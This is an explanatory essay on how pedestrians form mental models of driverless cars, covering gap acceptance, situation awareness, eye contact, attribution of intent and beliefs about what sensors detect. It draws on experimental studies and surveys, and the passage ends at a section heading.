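# Pedestrians' mental models of driverless cars

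## What is a mental model, and how does it guide a pedestrian?

A mental model is a person's lasting set of beliefs about how something works, which they use to explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. Psychologists developed the idea to explain reasoning, and engineers borrowed it to explain how people operate machines. Traffic researchers now apply it to pedestrians who encounter automated vehicles, in which a computer does the driving, whether or not a person is inside. A driverless car is an automated vehicle with no human driver on board, such as a robotaxi.

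Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo was deploying driverless cars in 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The Star also reported that month that Uber and the Chinese company Pony AI planned to deploy 2,000 robotaxis in Europe.

A woman stands at the kerb of a two-lane street, seven metres wide, with no traffic light or marked crossing. A robotaxi is 40 metres away in the far lane, travelling at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second. Its time to arrival (the distance to the point where she would cross, divided by the car's current speed) is four seconds. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she needs five seconds to cross and will be in the far lane for the second half of that time. If she sets off now and the car holds its speed, it will hit her. If it starts braking now, a mild deceleration of about 1.3 metres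 per second squared will stop it before it reaches her.

The pedestrian can't decide whether to cross from the arithmetic alone. She has to rely on her beliefs about the car, and three matter most. The first is what the car detects, including whether it has detected her standing beside a parked van. The second is when it will brake, because for a second or two a car that brakes late looks exactly like one that isn't going to brake. The third is whom it yields to, because a car that has detected her may still drive on if it has the right of way.

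Traffic researchers use the term "gap acceptance" for her decision whether to cross in the time or distance left before a vehicle arrives. The smallest gap she will accept is her critical gap. Rodríguez Palmeiro, Van der Kint and colleagues (2018) measured critical gaps in both seconds and metres in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*. If her critical gap is three and a half seconds, she steps out in front of this robotaxi, but if it is six seconds, she waits.

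### Where the idea comes from

Accounts of mental models usually start with *The Nature of Explanation* (Craik, 1943), which proposed that thinking predicts events in three steps. The mind translates an outside process into symbols, works on them to arrive at other symbols, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. Craik compared this to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations so that its output rises and falls as the water does. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can try out several actions there and react to a danger before it arrives. A pedestrian at the kerb, for example, can imagine crossing the road before stepping out.

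Craik also recognized that any working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere, either because it has properties the real thing lacks or because it lacks properties the real thing has. Someone who pictures a robotaxi as an ordinary car with an invisible driver can make both mistakes at once, by assuming that the car looks in one direction at a time and by overlooking the sensors that cover its sides and rear.

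Craik still thought that reasoning ran on verbal rules, according to *What are mental models?*, an introduction to the later theory. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird broke with that view in a 1983 book. *Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) sets out his theory that people form mental models of the scenes they see and the descriptions they understand, with each model representing one possibility. People accept a conclusion if it holds in every model they have built, and they reject it if they find a counterexample, a possibility that fits the facts but not the conclusion.

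People build too few mental models. In one experiment, members of the public drew conclusions from pairs of either-or statements. Just over 20% of their conclusions were right when the statements left two possibilities open, and fewer than 5% when they left five. Princeton students did better, but their accuracy also fell, from about 75% to under 30%. The most common conclusions fitted only one possibility. In another experiment Johnson-Laird reports, people searched harder for a counterexample when a conclusion seemed absurd, and tended to stop at the first model when the conclusion seemed believable.

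These were verbal puzzles about who is in which city and which diners drink wine, and participants didn't have to decide within four seconds. But a crossing has the same structure. When the robotaxi slows down, it may be slowing for the woman, to let a passenger out, or to turn. If she already finds it believable that robotaxis stop for everyone, she will build a model in which it is slowing for her, and she has little reason to look for another.

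Johnson-Laird's models are built on the spot, from whatever is in front of the person. A second use of the term, also from 1983, refers to people's more durable beliefs about the devices they use. Norman's *Some Observations on Mental Models* distinguishes four things. The target system, *t*, is here the robotaxi. The conceptual model, *C(t)*, is the accurate and complete account of it that an engineer or teacher devises. *M(t)* is what the user actually believes about it, and *C(M(t))* is a researcher's account of those beliefs. Everything that interviews and experiments reveal about pedestrians' beliefs is *C(M(t))*, because nobody can observe *M(t)* directly.

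Norman watched experienced users think aloud as they did sums on pocket calculators. They pressed the CLEAR button several times before each new problem, whichever calculator they had, although only the simplest type needed clearing. Many knew that the extra presses were unnecessary, but using one rule for every calculator saved them from having to remember how the machines differed. The equivalent for a pedestrian might be "wait until it has stopped", which works for a robotaxi, a bus or a car whose driver is on the phone, and doesn't depend on any belief about sensors. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people are bad at using them to work out what will happen next, and that people mix up similar devices. The models usually aren't technically accurate, and they don't need to be as long as they work well enough.

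Norman also wanted a mental model to match the states of a machine that its user can observe. This criterion is hard to apply to a robotaxi because a pedestrian can see its speed, distance and braking, which researchers call kinematic cues, but not what it has detected. The pedestrian's perceptual beliefs, meaning beliefs about what another agent has or has not detected, therefore have to rest on inference.

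### From control rooms to the kerb

Engineers took up mental models because automation changed what operators do. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, describe a shift from steering a system by hand to monitoring a machine that steers it, where the operator's job is to notice failures, diagnose them and compensate for them. The operator has to estimate quantities that no display shows and make sense of events that nobody planned for. Measuring performance alone won't explain why one operator catches a fault and another misses it. According to *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report on what software users know, older human-factors research had studied only performance and avoided the concepts behind it, and the study of mental models was a way past that limit.

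Rouse and Morris compared the definitions in use and kept what they had in common. They define mental models as the mechanisms by which people describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict its future states. If "mental model" just means knowledge, then research on it can only conclude that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks", and they concede that their own definition doesn't entirely escape this problem. But it does specify which knowledge counts and what it is for. The woman may know who owns the robotaxi company and what a ride costs, but this knowledge belongs to the mental model she uses to cross only if it changes what she expects the car to do.

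Forming and using a mental model is harder for a pedestrian than for an operator. An operator has controls, training, a manual, usually a display, and hours of practice with one machine. A pedestrian has a few seconds with a machine that someone else chose to put on the street. The closest thing she has to a control is her own body, since she can put a foot on the road and see what happens.

Pedestrians only watch driverless cars, unless they also ride in them, and this probably limits what they can learn. Rouse and Morris cite a 1982 experiment by Kessel and Wickens, who trained some people to control a system by hand and others only to monitor it under automatic control. When both groups then had to monitor the system, those with manual training did clearly better, and Kessel and Wickens inferred that the two kinds of training had produced different mental models. The experiment used a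 laboratory control task, however, so the result may not apply to pedestrians on a street.

### Three levels of awareness

A pedestrian has to apply general beliefs to the current situation. The standard account of how people do this is the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness, which became influential in aviation before it was applied to road traffic. It has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues adapted Endsley's diagram for a pedestrian and an automated vehicle.

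At the kerb, the woman perceives features of the road and the vehicle, including the width of the street, the car's distance and speed, and whatever she can see behind the windscreen, where in an ordinary car she might find a driver's eyes or a waving hand. She combines these into an understanding of the situation, for instance that this is a robotaxi with nobody in the front seat and that it has begun to slow. She uses that understanding to predict where the car will be in the next few seconds, then decides whether to cross based on the prediction and acts on her decision. Environmental and individual factors affect every stage. Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues list preconceptions, trust, knowledge and expectations among the individual factors.

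In *Evaluation of external HMI in autonomous vehicles* (2021), the Chinese researchers Jiang, Zhuang and Ma built a similar crossing model and used it to examine what a pedestrian needs from an external interface at each level. An external interface, or eHMI, is any set of lights, symbols, text or sounds on a vehicle that communicates its state or intention to people outside. A signal has to be easy to notice, then easy to understand, and then helpful for prediction, for example by displaying the car's current speed. A red light on the front of a car may be easy to see but still ambiguous, because it could mean either that the pedestrian should stop or that the car will.

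Pedestrians' lasting beliefs are a fairly minor part of both accounts. Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues list them among the individual factors, and Jiang and colleagues identify the role of mental models as a topic for future research.

### Two layers: the lasting model and the momentary one

Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe (2021), in *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-automated Driving Car Interaction*, describe two layers of a pedestrian's thinking. The lower layer is the mental model, which she builds up over long experience. The upper layer is the situation model, which applies the mental model to one encounter and covers what the car is doing now and will do next. The mental model supplies the situation model with prior information both when the pedestrian works out what the car's behaviour means and when she predicts what will follow.

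The woman uses her prediction to identify hazards and form a perceived risk. She compares this with her target risk, the level she is willing to accept, and crosses if the perceived risk is no higher. Liu and colleagues take this comparison from risk homeostasis theory, which holds that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk near a level they find acceptable. By this theory, anything that makes robotaxis seem safer, accurately or not, should lead people to accept smaller gaps when crossing in front of them.

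The two layers help to explain how a person can read a signal correctly and still not know what to do. Liu and colleagues imagine a car that displays "you go first". The pedestrian understands the words, but she doesn't know how long she has before the car drives off, or under what conditions it displays the message, particularly if she has no idea how far its sensors reach. She has information about this moment but lacks the lasting beliefs that would let her do much with it.

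In Liu and colleagues' diagram, the mental model feeds understanding and prediction but not perception, which seems to be an omission. In Endsley's fuller theory, expectations also help direct attention, and that seems right for pedestrians on a street. Someone who believes that a car has no driver may stop checking the windscreen and watch the front wheels instead, while someone who believes that it always stops may not watch it at all.

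### How each kind of error goes wrong

An error in perception can endanger the woman even if everything she believes about robotaxis is true. Suppose she thinks the car is going 25 km/h when it is going 36. She would then think she had nearly six seconds to cross when she had only four, and knowing more about automation would not stop her from stepping into a gap that was too short.

A pedestrian makes an error of understanding when she sees everything correctly but misinterprets it. Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues point out that she may be unable to tell a distracted driver in an ordinary car from the occupant of an automated vehicle who is reading a newspaper. The newspaper doesn't matter if the computer is driving, but if the man reading it is driving, nobody is watching the road, and a pedestrian who takes his car for an automated one may walk out in front of it. If she mistakes an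 automated car for an ordinary one, she is left waiting for eye contact that will never come. A "self-driving" sign on the door is only of limited help, because it doesn't guarantee that the computer is driving at that moment.

Engineers' levels of automation don't help a pedestrian tell what kind of car she is facing. The standards body SAE International grades vehicles from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a person drives with varying assistance. At level 3, the system drives but a person must take over when it asks. At level 4, the system needs no one to take over within set areas or conditions, and at level 5 it needs no one anywhere. Liu and colleagues count levels 3 to 5 as automated driving, in which the person inside takes no part in the driving task. A robotaxi with an empty front seat is a level 4 vehicle, but cars with someone at the wheel could be at almost any level and look much the same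 from the pavement.

A pedestrian can perceive and understand a situation correctly and still mispredict what the car will do. She may know that a robotaxi has stopped for her, hesitate, and then start across expecting it to keep waiting, just as it pulls away. If the car is still approaching, she may rely on her general beliefs about automated vehicles to predict its behavior. Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues describe two opposite errors that can result. A pedestrian who thinks that automated vehicles always yield may accept a short gap, while one who doubts their abilities may hold out for a long one. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliably the system performs. Overtrust exceeds that reliability, and undertrust falls short of it. Overtrust is more dangerous because it can lead to her being hit, whereas undertrust mostly wastes her time.

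### Does situation awareness explain anything?

Some researchers doubt that this vocabulary explains behaviour at all. We infer that the woman lost situation awareness from the fact that she stepped out in front of a car, then use that loss to explain why she stepped out. Used this way, the term is a judgement made afterwards by people who know the outcome, and no crossing could count as evidence against it.

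Defenders of the concept answer that researchers can measure awareness separately and then check whether it predicts performance. That is the right kind of answer, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. One meta-analysis found that measures of situation awareness correlated strongly with performance, but it included only positive, statistically significant correlations, so it was almost bound to find this.

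*Broken components versus broken systems*, a commentary on a critical article by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, gives a different reply. It argues that Dekker treats awareness as a component inside one person's head that can break, and that anyone who starts there will end up rejecting the concept. It proposes instead that whole systems lose awareness, not individual people. This view fits a street crossing fairly well. If a car gives no outward sign of having detected the woman, the information she needs exists in the car but never reaches her, and it would be odd to call that her lapse. But she still has to decide whether to cross, and the system view doesn't remove the need to find out what she believed when she decided.

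A researcher can avoid this circularity by asking a pedestrian what the car will do and then watching what it does. Few measures are that direct. Liu and colleagues asked people whether the car's behaviour was easy to predict, separately from whether they hesitated. This keeps belief and action apart but doesn't measure accuracy, because a person who is confidently wrong will also answer yes. The critical gap is observable and precise, but it doesn't identify the belief behind it. Two people can share a critical gap of four seconds when one expects the car to brake and the other expects to cross before it arrives.

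Researchers also need a car that is safe and behaves the same way for every participant. Many use a Wizard of Oz study, in which a person secretly drives a vehicle that participants are supposed to take for an automated one. Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues put a fake driver behind the wheel while the passenger drove with a joystick, and Liu and colleagues hid the real driver behind mirror film. The method can show what people do when they believe a computer is driving, but not whether their beliefs fit a real robotaxi, because a human controls the braking they see.

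## Where do first beliefs about driverless cars come from?

A pedestrian who meets a driverless car for the first time has usually dealt with thousands of human drivers. She also knows computers from her phone and her job, and she has probably read about self-driving cars, quite possibly because one crashed. Her first mental model has to come from what she has experienced and read, most of which concerns human drivers. Pedestrians particularly value eye contact with those drivers.

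### Can pedestrians see the driver?

In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019), AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues at MIT tested whether eye contact with an approaching driver is possible. They photographed a car at six distances, from 5 to 30 metres, in nine lighting conditions that included glare, shade and night. The driver looked straight ahead in some photographs and at the camera in others, and in some the seat was empty. They then showed the photographs online to two groups of 180 people. One group had to say whether the car had a driver, and the other had to say where the driver was looking. Both could answer that they couldn't see.

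People mostly couldn't see where the driver was looking. They answered "I can't see" 91% of the time at 15 metres and 60% of the time even at 5 metres. They could more easily tell whether there was a driver, but still answered "I can't see" about 60% of the time at 10 metres and 90% at 25 metres. When they did make a judgement, they were right 80% of the time about the driver's presence and 60% of the time about gaze, where guessing would have been right half the time.

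A car travelling at 20 mph covers 30 metres in 3.3 seconds, which AlAdawy and colleagues point out is less time than pedestrians want for a crossing. Anyone who crosses in front of the moving car must therefore have decided to cross before they could see who was in it. The same is true for a pedestrian watching a robotaxi 40 metres away, since they couldn't see the driver of an ordinary car at that distance either. AlAdawy and colleagues conclude that in most encounters pedestrians decide from the car's motion alone.

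In a study by AlAdawy and colleagues, 66% of participants said that they try to make eye contact with drivers when they cross, and 79% thought that pedestrians can see through a windscreen well enough to do so. After they saw twelve photographs, only 53% still thought so. AlAdawy and colleagues suggest that people make up the belief afterwards as an explanation. A pedestrian looks towards the windscreen, the car slows down, and she concludes that the driver saw her looking.

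Still photographs on a home computer are a harsh test because they leave out movement, and a pedestrian might notice a nod or a raised hand even when she can't make out the driver's eyes. The argument about timing also applies only to cars approaching at speed, not to one that creeps up to a crossing and stops a few metres away. Looking at the driver does some good even if the pedestrian sees nothing, though not for the reason pedestrians give, because the driver can see her. In one study that Habibovic and colleagues cite, about 68% of drivers stopped for a pedestrian who sought eye contact, compared with about 45% for one who didn't. A robotaxi has no driver to respond in this way.

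### Looking for a driver who isn't driving

*Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* (Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues, 2018) reports two Wizard of Oz experiments in Sweden on what happens when the person behind the wheel stops paying attention. The researchers used a right-hand-drive Volvo with a dummy steering wheel on the left. The real driver sat on the right, while the person on the left either pretended to drive or read a newspaper while the car supposedly drove itself. All 33 participants believed that it did.

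Nine people, mostly students, took part in the first experiment. They stood at the kerb, imagined a zebra crossing, and watched the car approach at about 12 km/h. Only one said they would start to cross before it stopped. The car had a strip of lights at the top of the windscreen that showed when it was in automated mode, about to yield, waiting or about to drive off. With the lights on, and after the researchers had explained them, three of the nine said they would start to cross before the car stopped.

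In the second experiment, 24 people walked across a lane in a parking garage to reach a ticket machine, and rated how safe they felt on a scale from 1 to 5. When the car approached with an apparently attentive driver, the median rating was 5. It fell to 3 when the person at the wheel was reading, and returned to 5 when the lights were on as well. When the car was already standing still, the medians for the same three conditions were 5, 4 and 5. If the car had gone past before they reached the lane, it made no significant difference who or what was driving. People seem to have been uneasy about stepping out in front of an automated car rather than about automation itself.

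Participants' comments were mostly about being noticed. "I did not know if it has noticed me at all", one said, and waited until the car had completely stopped. Another looked at the person in the driver's seat for a clue to whether the car would pull away, and got none. Several said they hadn't realised how much they relied on drivers, and some admitted they kept watching the driver even when they knew the car was in automated mode.

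People miss seeing the driver's face even though, on AlAdawy and colleagues' evidence, they can hardly ever see it. The low speed of the car in the garage probably explains part of this. The car began to brake 10 metres away and stopped about 3 metres from the corner where people emerged, and at such distances a glance through the windscreen might still help them decide what to do. People may also decide from the car's braking and then use the driver's face mainly to check that decision.

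Some of the drop from 5 to 3 may simply be a reaction to the alarming sight of a man reading a newspaper at the wheel. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat has no driver ignoring the pedestrian, so the size of the drop may not carry over to real driverless cars.

When researchers spell out who is in control of a car, people say they would adjust their behaviour. In *Crossing the street in front of an autonomous vehicle* (Sahaï, Labeye and colleagues, 2022), 462 French-speaking pedestrians imagined four encounters at a crosswalk and rated how often they would seek eye contact, from "never" to "always". The less the person in the automated car was involved in the driving, the less often participants said they would seek it, and they sought it least when that person wasn't watching the road. These answers are sensible, but they are predictions people made after reading a description of the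 car. Some of the Swedish participants knew the same thing about the car in front of them and still looked for the driver.

### What does the car want?

Pedestrians also carry over a way of explaining what vehicles do by giving the driver's reasons. They say that a driver slowed down to let them cross, or pulled out because he was in a hurry. They may or may not explain a computer's driving this way.

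Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke (2018), in *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior*, showed 49 people pictures of a car in eight situations, four of which involved giving way to someone at a crossing. 26 of them saw a car with a driver, and the other 23 saw one with an empty driver's seat. They all rated on a seven-point scale how intentional the car's behaviour was and how plausible various causes were, such as a conscious goal, a temporary state or an uncontrollable event.

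People's average ratings of intentionality were almost the same for the human-driven car (4.32) and the driverless car (4.42), and their ratings of the causes differed significantly in only three of more than fifty comparisons. But they saw undesirable behaviour as more intentional when nobody was in the car (3.71, against 2.97 for the human-driven car). Perhaps people allow for lapses of attention in a human driver but assume that a computer doesn't have them.

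Participants agreed with each other less about the driverless car than about the car with a driver on seven of the eight measures. Petrovych and colleagues measured agreement with a correlation coefficient that reaches 1 when everybody's ratings match. For intentionality it was 0.96 with a driver and 0.80 without, and for goals as a cause it was 0.94 and 0.83. On whether something in the car's surroundings had caused its behaviour, it fell from 0.64 to zero. People may use the same words for both cars without sharing an understanding of how those words apply to a computer, in which case an average rating is a poor guide to what any one pedestrian thinks.

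But only 17 of the 23 people who saw the empty seat said they had noticed that the car was driverless, so the other six may have thought they were rating an ordinary car. That mix alone would lower agreement within the group and bring the two averages closer together.

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked 54 Americans to watch short animations of traffic, seen from above, and explain what a blue car was doing. Half were told throughout that it was a "self-driving car" and the rest that it was a "car". Another 382 people then rated how far each explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. The label made no detectable difference. Even when the instructions asked only for a description of what the car did, 38% of the answers used language that implied a purpose, such as saying that the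 car waited "for pedestrians to cross". The raters also preferred explanations that mentioned goals, and thought them more helpful for judging when to trust the car.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of thinking the intentional stance, in which we predict what a system will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts on them. This helps at the kerb because, as Gyevnar and colleagues note, goals stay the same when circumstances change. Someone who intends to drive home will get there even if the usual road is closed, so an observer who knows the intention can predict the arrival without predicting the route. A pedestrian who assumes that a robotaxi is trying to reach its destination without hitting anyone can similarly predict that it will brake for her at a crossing, between parked cars or in a car park. She doesn't need to know anything about its software, and four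 seconds would be too short to use that knowledge.

To predict an action from a goal, a pedestrian also needs to know what the driver or car believes. A car that is trying not to hit her will brake for her only if it has detected her. With a human driver, she can tell whether he has seen her by looking at his face, or thinks she can. With a driverless car, she has to rely on her ideas about sensors, which may be wrong.

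A pedestrian may also misjudge the car's goal. In Habibovic and colleagues' example, she thinks a car is yielding to her when it is slowing for a turn. People misread human drivers too, but a driver who notices the mistake can shake his head. Petrovych and colleagues add that automated cars in cities prioritize avoiding collisions over making their intentions clear, so other people have to guess more. Interpreting the car's behavior in terms of goals still seems useful on balance, because it gives pedestrians a fair idea of what the car will try to do. It becomes dangerous when they treat it as evidence that the car has seen them.

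### What people expect of a computer

Some expectations of driverless cars are not based on human drivers. In *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival*, published in December 2025, Schwartz and Gronier report on online discussions with two groups of seven French speakers. They held the discussions in April 2021 and asked participants to imagine that fully autonomous vehicles would arrive in their town the following year.

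Participants expected driverless cars to follow traffic rules better than human drivers do, especially speed limits and giving way to pedestrians. They thought the cars would notice danger sooner and wouldn't be drunk, tired or distracted by a phone. "Technology will make fewer mistakes than humans", one participant said. Some participants imagined the cars sharing data with sensors on bus stops and billboards, so that the cars would detect every pedestrian, including those hidden from view.

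The same groups worried about bugs, hacking, lost network connections and cars failing to detect pedestrians. They doubted that a computer could foresee everything people do, such as a child suddenly throwing a ball into the road. So they believed both that a computer follows its rules without tiring, which is a reason to trust the car, and that its software can crash, which is a reason to be wary. The discussions don't show which belief pedestrians would have in mind at the kerb.

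Participants' predictions are also hard to separate from their wishes. In their second session, they agreed that the car should always let pedestrians cross, even where there is no crossing, that it should slow down gradually to show that it has detected them, and that it should stop well short of them. These are demands, and someone can insist that driverless cars ought to yield to everyone without believing that they will. After years of hearing how safe the cars are, though, people might come to expect them to.

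Participants also complained that nobody had told them how the cars behave or how a pedestrian should behave around them, which leaves the news as a source. Jelinski, Etzrodt and Engesser, in *Undifferentiated optimism and scandalized accidents*, analysed German coverage of autonomous driving because researchers regard the mass media as the public's main source of information. As the title suggests, the coverage offers two kinds of story, one indiscriminately optimistic and the other treating accidents as scandals.

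American surveys from before robotaxis became common show how quickly a crash could change opinion. In May 2016, a Tesla that was partly driving itself was involved in a fatal crash. After the crash became news, public awareness of self-driving technology rose by about ten percentage points and interest in it fell by about three (Fortune, 2016). The motoring association AAA found that the share of US drivers who would be too afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December (Korosec, 2018). In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Two months later, the share of drivers too afraid to ride was back up to 73%, and 63% of adults said they would feel less safe walking near a self-driving vehicle (FI Magazine, *AAA*, 2018).

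Both of these vehicles had a person in the driver's seat, so neither was a driverless car. A reader who doesn't keep track of the difference will treat them all as the same kind of car, much as Norman's calculator users had one rule for every machine. Most of these questions were also about riding in the cars. A story about a fatal crash can make someone afraid of self-driving cars, but it is unlikely to teach her how far away they start braking or what they fail to detect, which she would need to know to cross.

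### What does the word "self-driving" do by itself?

All of this reaches the pedestrian mixed up with the way the particular car is moving. Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomy bias*, separated the two. They showed 1,133 people in British Columbia eight short clips of pedestrians and cars at crosswalks without signals in Vancouver. As far as the researchers knew, every car had a human driver, but they told each participant that the cars in a random four of the eight clips were self-driving. Each clip therefore carried the self-driving label for about half the participants and the other label for the rest, so any consistent difference in the ratings had to come from the label.

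Participants rated whether the car had yielded properly, how safe the crossing was and how comfortable the pedestrian felt. Gill and colleagues then converted the effect of the self-driving label into seconds of passing time, the gap between the moment one road user leaves the point where their paths cross and the moment the other reaches it. On a scale from −10 to 10, each extra second of passing time raised the comfort rating by 1.12 points, and the label lowered it by 0.45 points on average. A car that people believe is self-driving therefore has to leave a pedestrian about 0.4 seconds more (0.45 / 1.12) to seem as comfortable as the same car with a driver. The equivalent figures were 0.25 seconds for yielding and 0.11 seconds for safety.

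These effects are small, and Gill and colleagues put more emphasis on how much people differ. They estimate that 41% of the population are sceptics, for whom the label lowers comfort as much as losing at least a second of passing time, 34% are optimists, for whom it raises comfort as much as gaining at least a second, and 25% fall in between. To make 85% of people as comfortable as they are with human drivers, self-driving cars would have to leave 3.7 seconds more passing time.

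I would not put much weight on those last figures.

Each person's estimate is based on only eight clips. Its typical standard error is 3.16 points on the comfort scale, nearly as large as the whole spread between people, which is 3.84 points. Much of the apparent disagreement is therefore probably noise, and the true shares of strong sceptics and strong optimists are likely smaller than they appear. The average is more reliable because it pools more than a thousand people.

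The label also affected what people thought they had seen. When Gill and colleagues revealed the deception, 102 participants said they had never believed it, but 60 of them had earlier reported differences in behaviour between the cars labelled self-driving and the others.

Questionnaires can give the opposite result. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites an Australian survey in which 493 people expressed a stronger intention to cross in risky situations in front of automated vehicles than in front of human-driven ones, and reported less risk and more trust. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the Australians were predicting their own behaviour in an imagined encounter, while the Canadians were judging how a stranger felt in a real one. A person may believe that a driverless car will brake for her and still find it unnerving to walk in front of it.

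### How do researchers find out what people believe?

Each of these methods gives researchers only what Norman called *C(M(t))*, an account of somebody else's mental model, and each distorts it differently. Interviews and focus groups are good for finding beliefs that nobody thought to ask about. One of Schwartz and Gronier's participants wondered how a pedestrian in a crowd would know that a car's signal was meant for her, which a rating scale would not have revealed. But people can only report what they are aware of. Two-thirds of AlAdawy and colleagues' participants said they try to make eye contact, and an interviewer who took this at face value would have concluded that pedestrians decide by looking at drivers' eyes.

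Researchers can collect ratings from hundreds of people and compare them easily, but self-ratings of understanding measure how well people feel they understand. In the virtual-reality study *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), an average of 78% of participants reported a high understanding of automated vehicles, while only 36% fully trusted how the vehicles behave on the road. Neither figure measures whether they could predict what a car would do next. Sanbonmatsu, Strayer and colleagues (2018) found that American consumers were generally confident in their views of self-driving cars, although many knew little about them, and that those who knew least held the most negative views.

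Gyevnar and colleagues asked people for explanations in their own words. Such explanations show which concepts people use, but not how literally they mean them. For example, people say that a laptop won't talk to the printer without believing that the laptop has feelings.

Gill and colleagues' indirect method can detect bias that people are unwilling or unable to report. Enthusiasm for self-driving cars correlated at only about 0.1 with the bias in people's ratings, and men were more enthusiastic than other participants but judged the supposedly self-driving cars more harshly. Gill and colleagues suggest that men may hold the technology to a higher standard because they trust it more. This can only be a guess, because the method measures the effect of a belief without identifying the belief. A low comfort rating could come from expecting the car to brake late, missing the presence of a driver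 or disliking robots.

The most direct way to check a mental model is to test the predictions people make from it. Habibovic and colleagues came close to this when they had people watch the car's lights, turn their backs to the road, and say what the lights meant and how sure they were. After a short explanation, all nine participants could interpret the signals for yielding, waiting and driving off, and seven could interpret the one for automated mode. A correct prediction doesn't reveal the reasoning behind it, so researchers have to ask about that too. It is safer to ask afterwards, because questions can change the beliefs they are meant to measure. For example, 104 of AlAdawy and colleagues' participants gave up the idea that they could see through a windscreen after being shown twelve photographs and asked a question about each.

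## What do pedestrians think the car can see, and what can it see?

A pedestrian has to estimate what a robotaxi has detected. She knows roughly how well she sees at night and that she can't see through a van, and she can assume the same of a human driver. A robotaxi's sensors don't work like eyes, and she can't tell from the pavement how they differ.

Robots vary widely in what they can perceive, and their appearance usually doesn't reveal it. The researchers Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke call this the perceptual belief problem.

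### Do people assume that robots see as humans do?

Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, ran four experiments with 155 participants, using a type of test psychologists developed to find out whether children understand that others can hold false beliefs. Participants watched a video in which someone put a ball into one of two baskets in front of Pepper, a humanoid robot. The experimenter then drew a curtain in front of Pepper, silently moved the ball to the other basket, and asked Pepper where it was. Pepper answered by pointing with one arm. An eye tracker recorded which arm participants looked at just before Pepper pointed, which showed whether they expected Pepper to know about the switch.

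In the first experiment, 30 people saw an opaque curtain and 30 saw a transparent one. Of the 13 who looked at either arm when the curtain was opaque, 11 expected Pepper to point to the old basket, as a person would who hadn't seen the switch. When the curtain was transparent, four of the ten who looked at an arm expected this, which is no different from guessing. People were fairly sure that the robot couldn't see through the opaque curtain, but much less sure that it could see through the transparent one. Thellman and Ziemke acknowledge that ten glances are too few to rule out a moderate preference either way.

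The second experiment tested whether people thought Pepper could hear. The baskets now made distinctive noises, so a person behind the opaque curtain could have worked out where the ball had gone. All eight people who looked at an arm looked at the same one. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that these people expected Pepper to hear and understand the noises. But according to the paper's description of the design, looking at that arm meant the opposite, so it isn't clear which belief the eight people held.

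In the third experiment, participants from the first experiment watched Pepper behave as if its eyesight were not human. It pointed either to the right basket from behind the opaque curtain or to the wrong basket from behind the transparent one. Only 26% of predictions were correct in the first video. After that single observation, 64% were correct in the second video, and between 69% and 75% were correct in the next three.

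A pedestrian is unlikely to learn so quickly by watching traffic. Each of Pepper's answers showed whether it had seen the ball move, but a robotaxi that drives past her without slowing may have failed to detect her, or it may have detected her and had the right of way.

In the last experiment, Thellman and Ziemke told 32 people what Pepper could and couldn't perceive before each of three videos, and told another 33 nothing. The informed group got 63% of its predictions right and the other group 44%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that verbal information may not help much. The evidence for this is weak, because the 65 people produced only 74 usable glances. In the video with the opaque curtain, the informed group did better by 42 percentage points (p = 0.02), so telling people that a robot can see through a curtain may well improve their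 predictions.

The results also may not carry over to cars. Pepper has a head and two eyes, which make it easy to compare with a person, while a robotaxi has a dome on its roof. Thellman and Ziemke expect similar results for other robots because, in research on how people infer beliefs, it makes little difference whether the character is a doll, a drawing or a real person. But dolls and drawings represent people, and people assume they have human senses.

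### What do people say about a car's senses?

*In the Eyes of the Beheld* (Thellman, Pettersson and colleagues, 2023) examines whether people think that self-driving cars see what human drivers see. In interviews reported in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), people who use partly automated cars thought their cars perceived more than a person in some respects and less in others.

Participants explained the cars' limits in human terms. One said that in a crowded street "it senses everything and it will stop", as though the car could pay attention to only so many things at once. Some imagined that the system had a library of known objects and could not see anything outside it. These theories affected what participants did; one man, for example, avoided using the autopilot in places packed with tourists.

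In *Investigating Driver Perceptions of Semi-Autonomous Vehicle*, Mersinger (2025) surveyed drivers about what such cars can detect and discern in 28 driving conditions, and what they would expect the car to do in 17 matching scenarios. Drivers who felt confident using driver-assistance systems rated the cars' abilities more highly, while those who had used the systems more were more critical. Mersinger urges caution about these findings because the statistical model fitted the data poorly. In several scenarios, what drivers thought the car could sense didn't match what they expected it to do.

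A driver whose car fails to react to a cyclist has to brake, and remembers it, but a pedestrian may form an opinion without any such experience. *Perceived Safety and Comfort of Pedestrian Interactions with Self-driving Vehicles* (Gill and Bigazzi, 2023) quotes one example from Canada: "Heard that they do not identify persons of colour as persons". The commenter was worried that the car would detect someone and put them in the wrong category, not that its sensors wouldn't reach far enough.

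### What do the sensors detect?

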